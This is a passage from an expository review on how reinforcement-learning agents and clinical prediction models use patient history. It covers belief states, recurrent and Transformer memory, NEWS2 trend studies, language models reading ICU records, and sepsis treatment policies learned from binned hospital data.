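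If the model is right, a belief state loses nothing the agent needs to choose its actions, and some optimal policy depends on the belief alone. But nobody has an exact model of a patient. The belief also covers only the situations the designer listed, so a model with the two states "worsening" and "recovering" cannot represent how much paracetamol the patient has taken. And a realistic model may have so many hidden states that exact updates are impractical.

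### How long a window must be

Belief states also help explain when a short window is enough. An agent might discard everything older than the last $t$ steps, assume that all hidden states were equally likely at the start of that window, and update its belief from there. If it ends up with nearly the same belief as an agent with the full history, it has lost almost nothing by discarding the older steps.

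Golowich and colleagues prove that this happens when the observations are informative enough. Take any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$, and let $O^\top b$ and $O^\top b'$ be the probabilities they imply for the next observation. The condition is that, for some $\kappa > 0$,

$$\lVert O^\top b - O^\top b' \rVert_1 \ge \kappa\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1$$

where the double bars mean adding up the absolute differences in probability. In words, beliefs that differ substantially must lead to noticeably different predictions. The condition restricts only the observations, not how the hidden state changes. In the example with drops in pressure, $\kappa$ is exactly 0.5.

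The proof follows the two agents' beliefs over time. Moving both forward by the same transition can't push them apart. A single misleading observation can, but on average each new observation brings them closer. In the paper's informal statement, with $S$ hidden states, the average distance after $t$ steps is at most

$$S\,(1 - \kappa^4)^t$$

With two states and $\kappa = 0.5$, a window of 47 readings brings this error below 0.1, so the two probabilities of worsening differ by less than 0.05 on average. The growth rate matters more than the exact figure, which is an upper limit, and the informal version may hide constants. Making the error ten times smaller takes only about 36 more readings. For a near-optimal policy, the window has to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length.

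The condition can fail even when every pair of states gives different observation probabilities. If a third kind of patient has a pressure drop with probability 0.55, an agent that is sure it has this kind of patient predicts the same chance of a drop as an agent that is evenly split between worsening and recovering. The two beliefs differ completely but give the same prediction, so $\kappa$ is zero. In general, the condition requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states. Golowich and colleagues show that being able to distinguish every pair of states is not enough to make planning efficient.

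In the T-maze corridor, $\kappa$ is also zero, because the walls look the same whichever way the sign pointed. It is zero too for the user's request to see every email before it is sent. The theorem therefore covers conditions that keep producing symptoms, such as a worsening infection, but not facts that appeared once and left no trace. Its guarantee holds on average over histories, so a short window may still mislead the agent about a few unusual patients.

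### Recurrent networks

When no model is available, a *recurrent network* can learn the update function $g$ from data. The state is a list of numbers, often 64 or more, and the network computes a new list at every step. Two common designs, the LSTM and the GRU, use gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each old entry to keep. A GRU is a little like a running average that computes a new $\lambda$ for each entry at every step.

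*Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) describes an early example from 2015, in which Hausknecht and Stone replaced an earlier agent's stack of Atari frames with an LSTM that read one frame at a time. The new agent matched the earlier one's scores and handled incomplete observations better.

What a recurrent network keeps depends on how its designers train it. They can train it so that a second network can reconstruct earlier observations from its state. This penalises the recurrent network for losing any detail, even a potassium reading from two days ago that ten later readings have made irrelevant.

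Another option is to train the network to predict the next observation from the state and the next action. This lets the network drop the old potassium reading but encourages it to keep track of whether the blood pressure is rising or falling. The weakness is that the network can lose facts that don't affect the next observation. The whole T-maze task depends on the sign, but the sign doesn't help predict the next stretch of corridor, so this training does little to preserve it, whereas training for reconstruction would.

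Designers can also skip both targets and train the state on reward alone. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020) argue against this in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, because with a prediction target the state can become accurate before the policy has learned to make good decisions. They trained a GRU on hourly records from 20,587 intensive-care admissions to predict the next observation, then learned a treatment policy from its state. The policy's estimated return on held-out patients was lower when they trained the network through policy learning alone.

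Romero-Hernández and Camara trained their GRU to predict both the next hour's observations and whether the patient would die by 30 days after discharge. The mortality target encourages the network to keep information that matters only in the long run. Zhao's warning about compact states that predict well still applies to both targets.

### An early test on hospital records

In *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared seven ways of encoding a patient's history. They used the records of 19,418 sepsis patients, with 33 vital signs and laboratory values at each step. The treatment at each step was one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. In some runs they added five demographic facts, such as age.

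Six of the encoders were recurrent, and the seventh was a plain autoencoder, in effect a learned snapshot. Killian and colleagues trained each encoder to predict the next observation, with states of 4 to 256 numbers. They then learned a treatment policy from each encoder's states and estimated its return from the recorded data using weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen.

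| Encoder | Error in predicting the next observation | Estimated return, compared with the plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled dynamics module | 0.465 | Lower |
| Basic recurrent network | 0.466 | Higher |
| Approximate information state | 0.468 | Higher |
| ODE-RNN | 0.470 | Lower |
| Plain autoencoder (no history) | 0.480 | – |
| Neural CDE | 0.489 | Much higher |
| Deep signature transform | 0.586 | Lower |

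History barely improved the predictions, with the best recurrent encoder's error only 3% lower than the plain autoencoder's. The policies differed much more. The Neural CDE predicted slightly worse than the plain autoencoder but led to by far the best policy, while the encoder with the lowest error led to a worse policy than the autoencoder did. Prediction error is therefore a poor guide to which state will produce the best decisions, at least on these data.

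Only three of the six recurrent encoders beat the plain autoencoder, so the results support a weaker claim than Killian and colleagues' conclusion that recurrent states are better in settings like this one. The success of the Neural CDE is still suggestive, because it treats the record as a continuous curve and updates its state in response to changes in the measurements, which may make trends easier to pick up. Nobody tested this, though, and Killian and colleagues leave open whether the learned states capture improvement and decline.

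Prediction stopped improving once the state reached around 64 numbers. States trained to correlate with standard severity scores separated survivors from non-survivors more clearly, but improved neither the predictions nor the policies. The data preparation may have hidden some of the value of history, because it filled gaps with earlier values or values from similar patients, and the encoders' input didn't mark which values were real. The section on treatment policies covers how such choices, and cruder ways of truncating and averaging the record, affect what an agent learns.

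### What newer comparisons change

A recurrent network can score better for reasons other than memory. Tao and colleagues trained agents to control simulated walking robots and hid part of the state from some of them. In several tasks, recurrent agents that saw only part of the state beat memoryless agents that saw all of it. Memory could at most have recovered what the memoryless agents already saw, so the recurrent network must have helped in some other way, for example by being easier to train. Similar effects could account for some of the differences between Killian's encoders.

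Tao and colleagues recommend testing memory only on tasks where giving an otherwise identical agent more information improves its score. On their set of such tasks, two recurrent methods and a Transformer beat agents without memory, but none matched the agents that received the extra information.

A *Transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, stores a record of each step and computes which records to draw on at each decision. This often works no better than compressing everything into a fixed list of numbers, as a recurrent network such as a GRU does. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) tested agents on new tasks without further training, and replacing a GRU with a Transformer or a state-space model, another recent design, lowered performance in every case. *RLBenchNet* (2025) reports more even results, with recurrent networks robust on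 tasks that need short memory and Transformers excelling on complex, long ones.

Much may depend on how long the agent runs. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks of 500 steps and then let them run for 4,000. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and then a door. Once it knows where both are, it should open more doors per 500 steps. In another, it must reach goals in a maze. Wang and colleagues also tested their own design, a Transformer that reads up to 32 recent steps in full and rewrites a short summary of everything earlier.

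| Memory | Size after 4,000 steps | Doors, 500-step task | Doors, last 500 of 4,000 steps | Maze goals, last 500 of 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 40 steps | 246 KB | 24.1 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| GRU | 3 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| Transformer with full history | 24.6 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Recent steps and rewritten summary | 250 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 |

At the training length, the four agents performed fairly similarly on the door task. Over the longer run, the agent with the full history did badly even though it had every fact it needed. Erasing its memory at the start of each attempt in the maze did not prevent the decline, so a build-up of old records can't be the whole explanation. The decline may be partly because the Transformer had never processed such long histories in training. The agent with the 40-step window also encountered positions it had not seen in training, so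 the history missing from its window may not be the only cause of its collapse.

Hospital policies may face the same risk. The records that Killian and colleagues used cover about three days per patient, but some patients stay for weeks. A test on held-out records of the same length would not show whether the encoder still works on day ten.

An agent also has to discard information that is no longer true. If a surgeon stops a patient's bleeding, the drop in blood pressure before the operation is little help in predicting what will happen next. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this, using a chain of T-mazes in which each new sign replaces the last, and coloured cubes that jump to new places. Recurrent agents updated their memory more reliably than Transformers, which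 often failed at anything beyond simple retention. Shchendrigin and colleagues credit the gates, which let a recurrent network learn when to forget.

The gates were not enough in a harder test by Wang and colleagues, who moved the key and door every 500 steps. No new sign showed the new positions, so the agent had to search for them. The GRU opened an average of 1.6 doors per new layout and the full-history Transformer opened 0.8. The agent with the rewritten summary opened 9.4, but it recovered in only about a third of the layouts.

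## What a patient's trend adds to the current reading

On a real ward, the trend may matter less than the examples so far assumed, because a patient who is getting worse often has abnormal readings already, and these may contain most of what the trend would show. Researchers have mainly studied this by comparing predictions of *deterioration* made with and without earlier readings. Deterioration usually means death, cardiac arrest or a transfer to intensive care.

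### How an early warning score works

An early warning score turns one set of bedside readings into a single number. Hospitals in England use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which runs from 0 to 20. Nurses record the patient's breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness, and whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen. Each item adds up to 3 points, depending on its range. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* reproduces the points table, in which 12 to 20 breaths per minute score 0, 21 to 24 score 2, and 25 or more score 3. A total of 5 triggers an urgent response, and 7 triggers an emergency one.

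Here are two invented patients, with points in brackets. Their pulse, temperature and consciousness are normal throughout.

| | Patient A, six hours ago | Patient A, now | Patient B, six hours ago | Patient B, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 16 (0) | 22 (2) | 26 (3) | 22 (2) |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% (0) | 95% (1) | 91% (3) | 95% (1) |
| Extra oxygen | No (0) | No (0) | Yes (2) | No (0) |
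| Systolic pressure | 125 (0) | 98 (2) | 88 (3) | 98 (2) |
| NEWS2 | 0 | 5 | 11 | 5 |

Both patients now score 5, although A is getting worse and B is recovering. Even a series of scores can miss a trend. A breathing rate that climbs from 12 to 20 breaths per minute scores 0 throughout, and a rate of 21 scores 2.

### Do trends differ between patients who live and die?

Loisa, Kallonen and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality*, followed 11,331 patients who spent at least three days on general wards in three Finnish hospitals. They took each patient's median score on the original NEWS for each of the first three days. Among the 110 patients who died on days 4 to 7, the typical score rose from 5.0 on the first day to 6.0 on the third, while among the survivors it fell from 1.5 to 1.0.

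The trends differed, but the groups were already 3.5 points apart on the first day, and the trends widened the gap by only 1.5. A doctor who sees a score of 6 today already knows that the patient is at high risk. Loisa and colleagues did not test whether also knowing that the score was 5 earlier would improve the forecast. Some survivors' scores rose, and some non-survivors' scores fell. The study also left out 7,629 admissions of less than three days, which would include patients who deteriorated fast enough to die or move to intensive care in that time.

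### Adding the trend to the latest value

Forecasts in this research are usually judged by their *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows, for every alarm threshold, what share of the deteriorating patients a score catches and what share of the others it flags by mistake. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

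Two patients can have the same NEWS2 score even though only one of them later deteriorates. A score that included the trend could rank that patient higher, but this would raise the AUROC noticeably only if such pairs were common.

In 2019 there was very little evidence on whether vital sign trends help predict deterioration. Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues (2019), in *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration*, screened 7,366 references and found two eligible studies. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for one and very low for the other. The weaker study, by Kellett and colleagues, compared the first and last five days of 44,531 Canadian admissions. Points for breathing rate rose in patients who died and fell in survivors, but the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also couldn't show what a trend would have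 predicted at the time, because ward staff don't know in advance which five days will be the last of an admission.

The other study, by Churpek and colleagues, is more useful because it measured how much trend features added to the current value. It covered 269,999 admissions in Illinois, with readings about every four hours.

| Vital sign | AUROC, current value alone | With the most helpful feature added | With the least helpful feature added |
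|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 0.70 | 0.73 (highest earlier value) | 0.69 (lowest earlier value) |
| Oxygen saturation | 0.59 | 0.63 (lowest earlier value) | 0.57 (slope or last change) |
| Heart rate | 0.63 | 0.66 (slope) | 0.63 (last change) |
| Systolic pressure | 0.61 | 0.64 (slope) | 0.61 (last change or running average) |
| Temperature | 0.57 | 0.58 (slope, last change or variability) | 0.57 (other features) |

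Adding the slope of the previous six values raised the AUROC by an average of 0.013 across the vital signs. Adding the change since the last reading lowered it by an average of 0.002.

Random error probably explains much of that difference. If each reading has an independent error of size $\sigma$, the change between two readings has an error of about $1.41\sigma$. A slope fitted to six evenly spaced readings has an error of about $0.24\sigma$ per interval. But six four-hourly readings span 20 hours, so the slope is slow to reflect a sudden drop.

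For breathing rate and oxygen saturation, the best feature was the worst earlier value, which doesn't show the direction of change. A patient whose breathing rate is normal now but was 30 yesterday is improving, yet is presumably still at higher risk than one whose rate was normal all along. So history adds to a forecast partly by showing how ill the patient has been.

Another large study found almost no gain. In *Does adding risk-trends to survival models improve in-hospital mortality predictions?*, Wong, Taljaard and colleagues (2011) used nearly 160,000 admissions to a Canadian hospital and started from a model that calculated each patient's risk of death every day. They then added the change in risk since the previous day, the change since the current rise or fall began, and the number of days that rise or fall had lasted. All three were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but the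 model's concordance, which is closely related to the AUROC, rose only from 0.8790 to 0.8801.

Wong and colleagues point out that the original model was already very good, and that the typical stay of five days left little time for risk to change. Another likely reason is that the model's daily updates covered things like procedures and whether the patient was in intensive care, but not vital signs. A steady fall in blood pressure would not have shown up in the trend until it led to one of those events. The result is strong evidence against adding trends to that risk score, but weaker evidence about trends in vital signs.

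### Larger gains, and what else changed

Su, Chiu and colleagues (2022), in *Improved inpatient deterioration detection in general wards by using time-series vital signs*, report a much larger gain. They trained an LSTM on five vital signs from patients at a Taiwanese hospital to predict cardiac arrest. Its AUROC was 0.688 with one eight-hour window of readings, 0.762 with three and 0.808 with six. MEWS, an older points score, reached 0.649.

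However, a support vector machine, a simpler method, did better than the LSTM on a single window, reaching 0.729. The best model with history therefore beat the best one without it by 0.079 rather than 0.120. The support vector machine gained only 0.018 from the five extra windows. The validation data contained just 37 patients with an arrest, so an AUROC of 0.8 is uncertain by roughly 0.09 in either direction.

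How often nurses take readings can also make a patient's history look more informative than it is. A higher NEWS2 score calls for more frequent checks, so nurses measure sicker patients more often. When a window contained several readings, Su and colleagues kept the highest. The highest of three readings is, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above the patient's true average if the variation is normally distributed. A model could therefore detect the nurses' concern from the readings even if the patient's condition had not changed.

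Gonem, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration*, built a score for patients with respiratory disease from 31,590 hospital stays in Nottingham. Its 38 features cover current readings and recent changes, averages and variability. Its AUROC for predicting death or intensive care within 24 hours was 0.906, compared with 0.857 for NEWS2. Doctors also reviewed the notes of 1,100 stays and marked each deterioration that needed a change in treatment. With thresholds set so that both scores caught about 88% of the readings taken shortly before such events, NEWS2 raised false alarms on 43% of all sets of readings and the new score on 29%.

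That is a substantial improvement, but trends are only one possible cause. The new score also distinguishes six levels of extra oxygen where NEWS2 has two, uses exact values for most readings, and has weights fitted to patients from the same hospital. Still, some of its weights suggest that history matters. In the model for deteriorations that needed treatment, a high heart rate counted for less if the patient's recent average was also high. This resembles the comparison of a reading with its running average in the section on memory traces.

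When the thresholds gave both scores the same specificity, the new score detected only eight more deteriorations than NEWS2. Of 347 deteriorations, both scores detected 315, only the new score detected 12, only NEWS2 detected 4, and both missed 16.

Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues (2025), in *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, found twelve studies of changes to NEWS2. Three added trend data, and all three improved on the original. One added only the highest score from the past 24 hours and improved moderately. Another was the Nottingham study. The third, on patients recovering from heart surgery, also added more oxygen categories and the number of recent observations. Two other studies beat NEWS2 by changing only how the score handles oxygen, so some of the gain in models that combine trend data with oxygen changes may come from the oxygen changes. Riccalton and colleagues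 also warn that researchers may try many variables and publish the ones that work.

A fairer test would change only whether the model receives earlier values, and keep the vital signs, type of model and measurement schedule the same. Churpek's study comes closest, and its gains from adding earlier values were small.

### Better prediction and better treatment

A more accurate score doesn't necessarily help patients. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, reviewed studies that compared care with and without either score. Across eleven of them, the odds of dying in hospital were 21% lower with a score (95% confidence interval 6% to 34%). But 17 of the 20 studies in the review compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the score, and only one was randomised. Scott and colleagues rate the evidence as low certainty.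 It is hard to show that the score itself saves lives, so a gain of a few hundredths in AUROC is little reason to expect that adding a trend feature would save more.

Staff also need to know what to do with the information. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* argues that a score is useful only if it gives staff information they can act on and haven't already noticed. In *Nurses' experiences with continuous vital sign monitoring on the general surgical ward*, some nurses found trends hard to interpret, especially when readings were missing, and several wanted a clear protocol.

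However, these studies may underestimate how much trends matter for treatment. If a doctor sees a patient's pressure falling and gives a drug in time, the patient recovers, and the falling pressure looks like a false alarm in the data. Two patients can also have the same risk of dying but need opposite changes in treatment. AUROC does not measure this difference, so treatment policies need separate tests, such as evaluating them on patients grouped by how fast their NEWS2 is changing.

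### Language models reading patient records

A language model can receive much of a patient's record as text, so it isn't limited to the current reading. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use that record to judge if a patient is improving, stable or deteriorating. Senior doctors labelled 930 half-hour windows from 94 intensive-care stays after reviewing each stay in full, while the models saw only what was available at the time. The table shows how often the models' labels matched the doctors'.

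| What the model received | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current window only | 31.5% | 23.3% | 15.2% |
| Full history | 29.8% | 29.4% | 22.5% |
| Five retrieved windows | 40.2% | 28.8% | 31.5% |
| Structured memory | 45.9% | 31.2% | 25.3% |

Always giving the most common of the three labels would be right at least a third of the time, and ten of the twelve results are below that. The full history helped two of the three models and slightly hurt the other. The results are low partly because the doctors knew what happened next. If a patient was stable until a sudden bleed, no trend in the earlier readings could have revealed it.

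The structured memory contained recent readings, calculated trends, important events and written summaries. Removing the trends lowered Gemini's accuracy only from 45.9% to 45.1% and Qwen's from 25.3% to 24.8%, while removing the recent readings lowered both models' accuracy by more than seven points. The models may have been able to work out the trends from the rest of the memory, and Shen and colleagues ran each setup only once, so differences this small mean little. When GPT-5.4 used the structured memory instead of retrieved windows, the share of its recommendations that matched actions the doctors had marked as dangerous rose from 23% to 47%.

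In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) made patients' new respiratory readings better or worse at 4,545 points in real intensive-care records and kept everything earlier the same. The model, Qwen3-8B, estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. It raised its estimate at least 97% of the time when the readings got worse and lowered it at least 87% of the time when they improved.

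The size of the model's response was less balanced. Strongly worse readings raised its estimate by 45 percentage points, while equally strong improvements lowered it by 26. Some imbalance is unavoidable, because an estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. After Zeng and Zhang corrected for this, the model still reacted more to deterioration than to improvement when the change was moderate or strong, though slightly less when it was subtle. A model like this could be slow to lower its estimate when a patient is recovering.

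The model also relied too much on its own earlier estimate. With the readings unchanged, replacing an earlier estimate of 10% with one of 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points. On unaltered records, adding the model's earlier assessment increased its error in 46% of cases and reduced it in 30%, and the average error rose in all eight models tested. Instructions to look at the evidence first, or to distrust the earlier assessment, didn't solve the problem. But these were fairly small models, and the main one predicted little better than chance even without its earlier assessment (AUROC 0.545), so stronger models may behave differently.

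Shuffling the readings is another way to test whether a model uses their order. *Large language models surpass domain-specific architectures for antepartum electronic fetal monitoring analysis* (2025) did this with fetal monitoring recordings. The AUROC of a Llama model that read them as text fell only from 0.849 to 0.813, so most of its accuracy didn't depend on the order. Shuffling preserves the highest and lowest values, which were among the most useful features in Churpek's study.

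Some designers now calculate trends with ordinary code and give the language model the result. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes screening system, compares the earliest and latest values from the past year, ignores changes small enough to be noise, and assigns a label such as "rising" or "stable". The language model is instructed to copy the summary word for word. This prevents it from misreading the direction, but the label depends on only two values, so a patient whose blood sugar rose sharply in the spring and returned to its old level by the autumn would be labelled "stable".

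## Treatment policies learned from patient snapshots

A treatment policy recommends a drug and a dose, whereas an early warning score leaves the treatment to the staff. Researchers usually learn such policies by *offline reinforcement learning*, which uses recorded data instead of trying actions on patients. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment policy (Komorowski et al., 2018). Many later studies adopted its way of preparing hospital records, which divides them into four-hour time steps. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 sepsis studies, including the AI Clinician, and ten of them used only four-hour steps.

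Few researchers test these policies on patients. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies. In three, researchers had tried a policy on people, and in two they had used a simulator. In the other 45, they relied on *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates from recorded data how well a policy would do in use. In 43 of the 50 studies, the researchers had converted the records to regular time steps. When off-policy evaluation is the only test, any distortion from that conversion can affect both the policy and its evaluation.

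### From a hospital record to a state

In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) rebuilt the AI Clinician's model of sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Their version covers about 17,000 patients and mostly follows the original procedure.

The procedure starts with *time binning*, which groups irregular records into fixed windows and gives each window one value per variable. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure was 86 at 08:30, 77 at 09:30, 66 at 10:30 and 55 at 11:30. If the pipeline averages the readings, the 08:00 to 12:00 window gets a value of 71. A second patient with the same readings in reverse order also gets 71, although the first patient's latest reading is 55 and the second's is 86. In this respect a binned state is worse than a snapshot, because it leaves out even the latest reading.

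Binning also simplifies the treatments. In Sun and Tang's version, the action for a window is the total volume of fluid and the highest dose of vasopressor, so a patient who received a high dose for ten minutes looks the same as one who received it for four hours.

Many windows contain no value for some variables, since laboratory tests can be many hours apart. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, filled these gaps by carrying the last value forward, a common remedy. A blood test result from 06:00 can then still be in the state at 16:00, and it looks like a new one unless the state includes the result's age.

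The next step is clustering. In the ICU-Sepsis version, 47 numbers describe each window, and k-means replaces them with the label of the group whose centre is nearest. The AI Clinician had roughly 750 groups. All 47 numbers count towards the distance, so a change in one of them may have little effect. If each number has a variance of 1, the squared distance between two randomly chosen windows averages $2 \times 47 = 94$. Two windows that differ only in blood pressure, by two standard deviations, have a squared distance of 4 and could easily end up in the same group.

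The last step is to learn a policy. The treatments are again 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. For each group $s$ and treatment $a$, the pipeline counts how often patients moved to each group $s'$, and uses the share as a probability:

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{C(s, a, s')}{C(s, a)}$$

It then computes the policy with the highest survival rate in the resulting model. Choudhary and colleagues exclude treatments that doctors rarely gave in a particular group. Their threshold is 20 uses, compared with 5 for the AI Clinician.

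Counting moves this way discards which patient made each one. Suppose some patients pass through group 40 as they get worse and others as they recover. In the model, a patient can enter group 40 while getting worse and leave it as if recovering, even if no real patient ever did. Treatments that bring patients into group 40 while they are getting worse will then look better than they are.

The states contain some history. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) reports that their 47 numbers include the patient's fluid balance and the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. But the kinds of feature it lists don't include the direction or speed of change in any vital sign.

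### A benchmark in which history cannot matter

Choudhary and colleagues released their 716-state model as a benchmark called ICU-Sepsis so that researchers can compare learning algorithms without access to patient records. They warn against using it to draw conclusions about medical practice.

The ICU-Sepsis benchmark uses a table of next-state probabilities that depend only on the current state and treatment. The Markov property therefore holds by construction, even if it fails for the patients whose data were used to build the benchmark. An agent with memory can't do better on ICU-Sepsis than the best memoryless policy, so the benchmark can't be used to measure what a policy loses by ignoring history.

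| Policy | Survival rate |
|---|---|
| Actual patients in the data | 77% |
| Doctors' estimated policy, in the model | 78% |
| Random choice of treatment, in the model | 78% |
| Best possible policy, in the model | 88% |

The close match between the first two rows is weak evidence that the states are good. A model built by counting reproduces the average outcome in its data almost regardless of how it groups the patients. Even a model that put every patient into a single state would have a 77% survival rate if 77% of the stays in its data ended in survival.

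It is more surprising that random treatment does as well as the doctors. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the model contains only treatments that doctors gave fairly often, so even a random choice is a reasonable one. Doctors may also be responding to something that the state leaves out, such as a trend. Each treatment's estimated effect would then come only from the kind of patients doctors chose it for, which would make random treatment look as good as well-chosen treatment.

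Choudhary and colleagues also built 30 versions of the model with different random starting points for the clustering, and found no significant differences in their properties. In the experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, new starting points changed about three-quarters of the recommended treatments. These findings are compatible because two models can have similar survival rates and still recommend different drugs for the same patient.

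A policy based only on the current state may also change the vasopressor dose abruptly from one step to the next. Choudhary and colleagues note that sudden changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, so doctors adjust the dose gradually.

### Leaving out past treatment

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of leaving past treatments out of the state. They say three earlier sepsis studies with a similar learning method had left them out. They used the first 72 hours of 7,956 intensive-care stays, divided into one-hour steps. An LSTM summarised each patient's readings up to the current step. One version of the agent also received the total amounts of fluid and vasopressor given so far, and another did not.

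The agent without past treatments recommended some vasopressor at every step for every patient. Its recommended doses were about 1.6 to 1.8 times as high as the other agent's for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 times as high for fluids, although it is unclear from the paper's wording whether these figures refer to dose size or to how often the agent recommended larger doses. When Lu and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a GRU, the agent without past treatments recommended the maximum dose of both vasopressors and fluids most of the time.

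Lu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *confounding*, in which something missing from the state affects both the treatment and the outcome. Patients who have already had a lot of fluid tend to do worse, and doctors are less likely to give them more because too much can collect in the lungs. In the invented numbers below, 200 patients have the same current readings, and the patients within each row are alike except for the doctor's decision.

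| Fluid so far | Doctor gives more | Doctor gives no more |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80 patients, 90% survive | 20 patients, 85% survive |
| A lot | 20 patients, 60% survive | 80 patients, 70% survive |
| All patients | 100 patients, 84% survive | 100 patients, 73% survive |

Giving more fluid raises survival by 5 percentage points in patients who have received little so far and lowers it by 10 points in those who have already received a lot. An agent that doesn't know the past doses can't tell these patients apart, so it can learn only from the results for both groups combined. In those results, more fluid seems to raise survival by 11 points, because most of the patients who were given more were in the group that was doing better anyway.

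The agent would therefore give everyone more fluid and expect 84% to survive. Only 75% would survive, compared with 78.5% under the doctors. If nobody were given more fluid, 77.5% would survive, the best possible result for a policy that must treat all these patients alike. A policy with access to past doses could give more fluid only to patients who have had little, raising survival to 80%. Aliasing alone therefore lowers survival by 2.5 percentage points, and confounding lowers it by another 2.5 by leading the agent to choose the worse of its two options.

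The agents' behaviour fits this explanation, but Lu and colleagues could compare only how often each policy recommended each treatment. They had no ground truth for how many patients would have survived under any of the policies. The policies also varied with the random seed, a number that sets a network's starting values. Different seeds led to quite different vasopressor doses but similar estimated returns, and agents that weren't given past treatments were especially sensitive to the seed. Lu and colleagues trained each version five times and kept the run with the highest estimated return, so the exact ratios may be partly due to chance. The direction of the effect is more credible, because it was the same with both kinds of recurrent network and is what the argument about confounding predicts.

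Adding past treatments didn't make the policy safe either. The agent was still several times more likely than the doctors to give vasopressors to patients with low organ failure scores. It rarely gave high doses to the sickest patients, though doctors often did.

### When the effect appears before the cause

Binning can also put events in the wrong order. The patient in the example below is on an insulin infusion. Glucose is given in millimoles per litre, and anything above 10 is high.

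| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:00–12:00 | Glucose averages 7, and insulin runs at 2 units per hour |
| 13:00 | Glucose is 14 |
| 13:15 | A nurse raises the insulin to 5 units per hour |
| 15:30 | Glucose is 9 |

The nurse raised the insulin because the glucose was high, and the glucose then fell. Suppose a researcher divides the record into four-hour windows and pairs the readings from each window with the treatment in the next. The state is the average glucose before noon, which is 7. The action is the average insulin rate from 12:00 to 16:00, about 4.1 units per hour. The next state is the average of 14 and 9, or 11.5. In the binned record, the patient had normal glucose, received twice as much insulin, and then developed high glucose. The high reading that prompted the treatment now appears to be a result of it. Frost and colleagues call this error *causal inversion*.

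Researchers pair the windows this way to avoid a different error. If the state and the action came from the same window, the state would include the reading of 9, which the nurse couldn't have known at 13:15. Lu and colleagues avoided both problems by ending a window at the moment of treatment and moving any later readings into the next one, a step they note is rare in reinforcement learning. In the example, the 14 would then come before the extra insulin and the 9 after it.

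Frost and colleagues measured how often causal inversion occurs in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They looked for high glucose readings followed by an increase in insulin, and low readings followed by a decrease or a stop. When both events fall into the same window, binning reverses their order. This happened to more than 70% of the pairs even with one-hour windows, and to more with longer ones.

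A simple calculation shows why the share is so large. If a reading is equally likely to fall anywhere in a window of $w$ minutes, and the response comes $d$ minutes later, the probability that both fall into the same window is

$$1 - \frac{d}{w}$$

as long as $d$ is less than $w$. The median delay after a high reading was 14 minutes. For that delay, the probability is 77% with a one-hour window and 94% with a four-hour window. The faster staff respond to a problem, the more often binning reverses the order.

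Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose. For example, a dangerously low reading of 3 and a later reading of 9 average to a normal 6. And many windows contained several insulin changes, which binning merged into one.

### What binning does to a policy and its test

To test whether these errors matter, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, which let them treat virtual patients repeatedly. The US drug regulator accepts this simulator as a substitute for some animal tests. It updated the glucose of 30 virtual patients every ten minutes. A moderately good policy stood in for the clinician and made decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours.

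This policy generated the records, which Frost and colleagues prepared in several versions. One kept the original timing, and two used windows of two and four hours. An interpolated version kept every ten-minute reading but treated a dose held for an hour as six separate decisions. On each version, they trained agents with three algorithms, one that copies the clinician and two that try to improve on the clinician. They repeated each training run 50 times and tested the agents on virtual patients not used in training.

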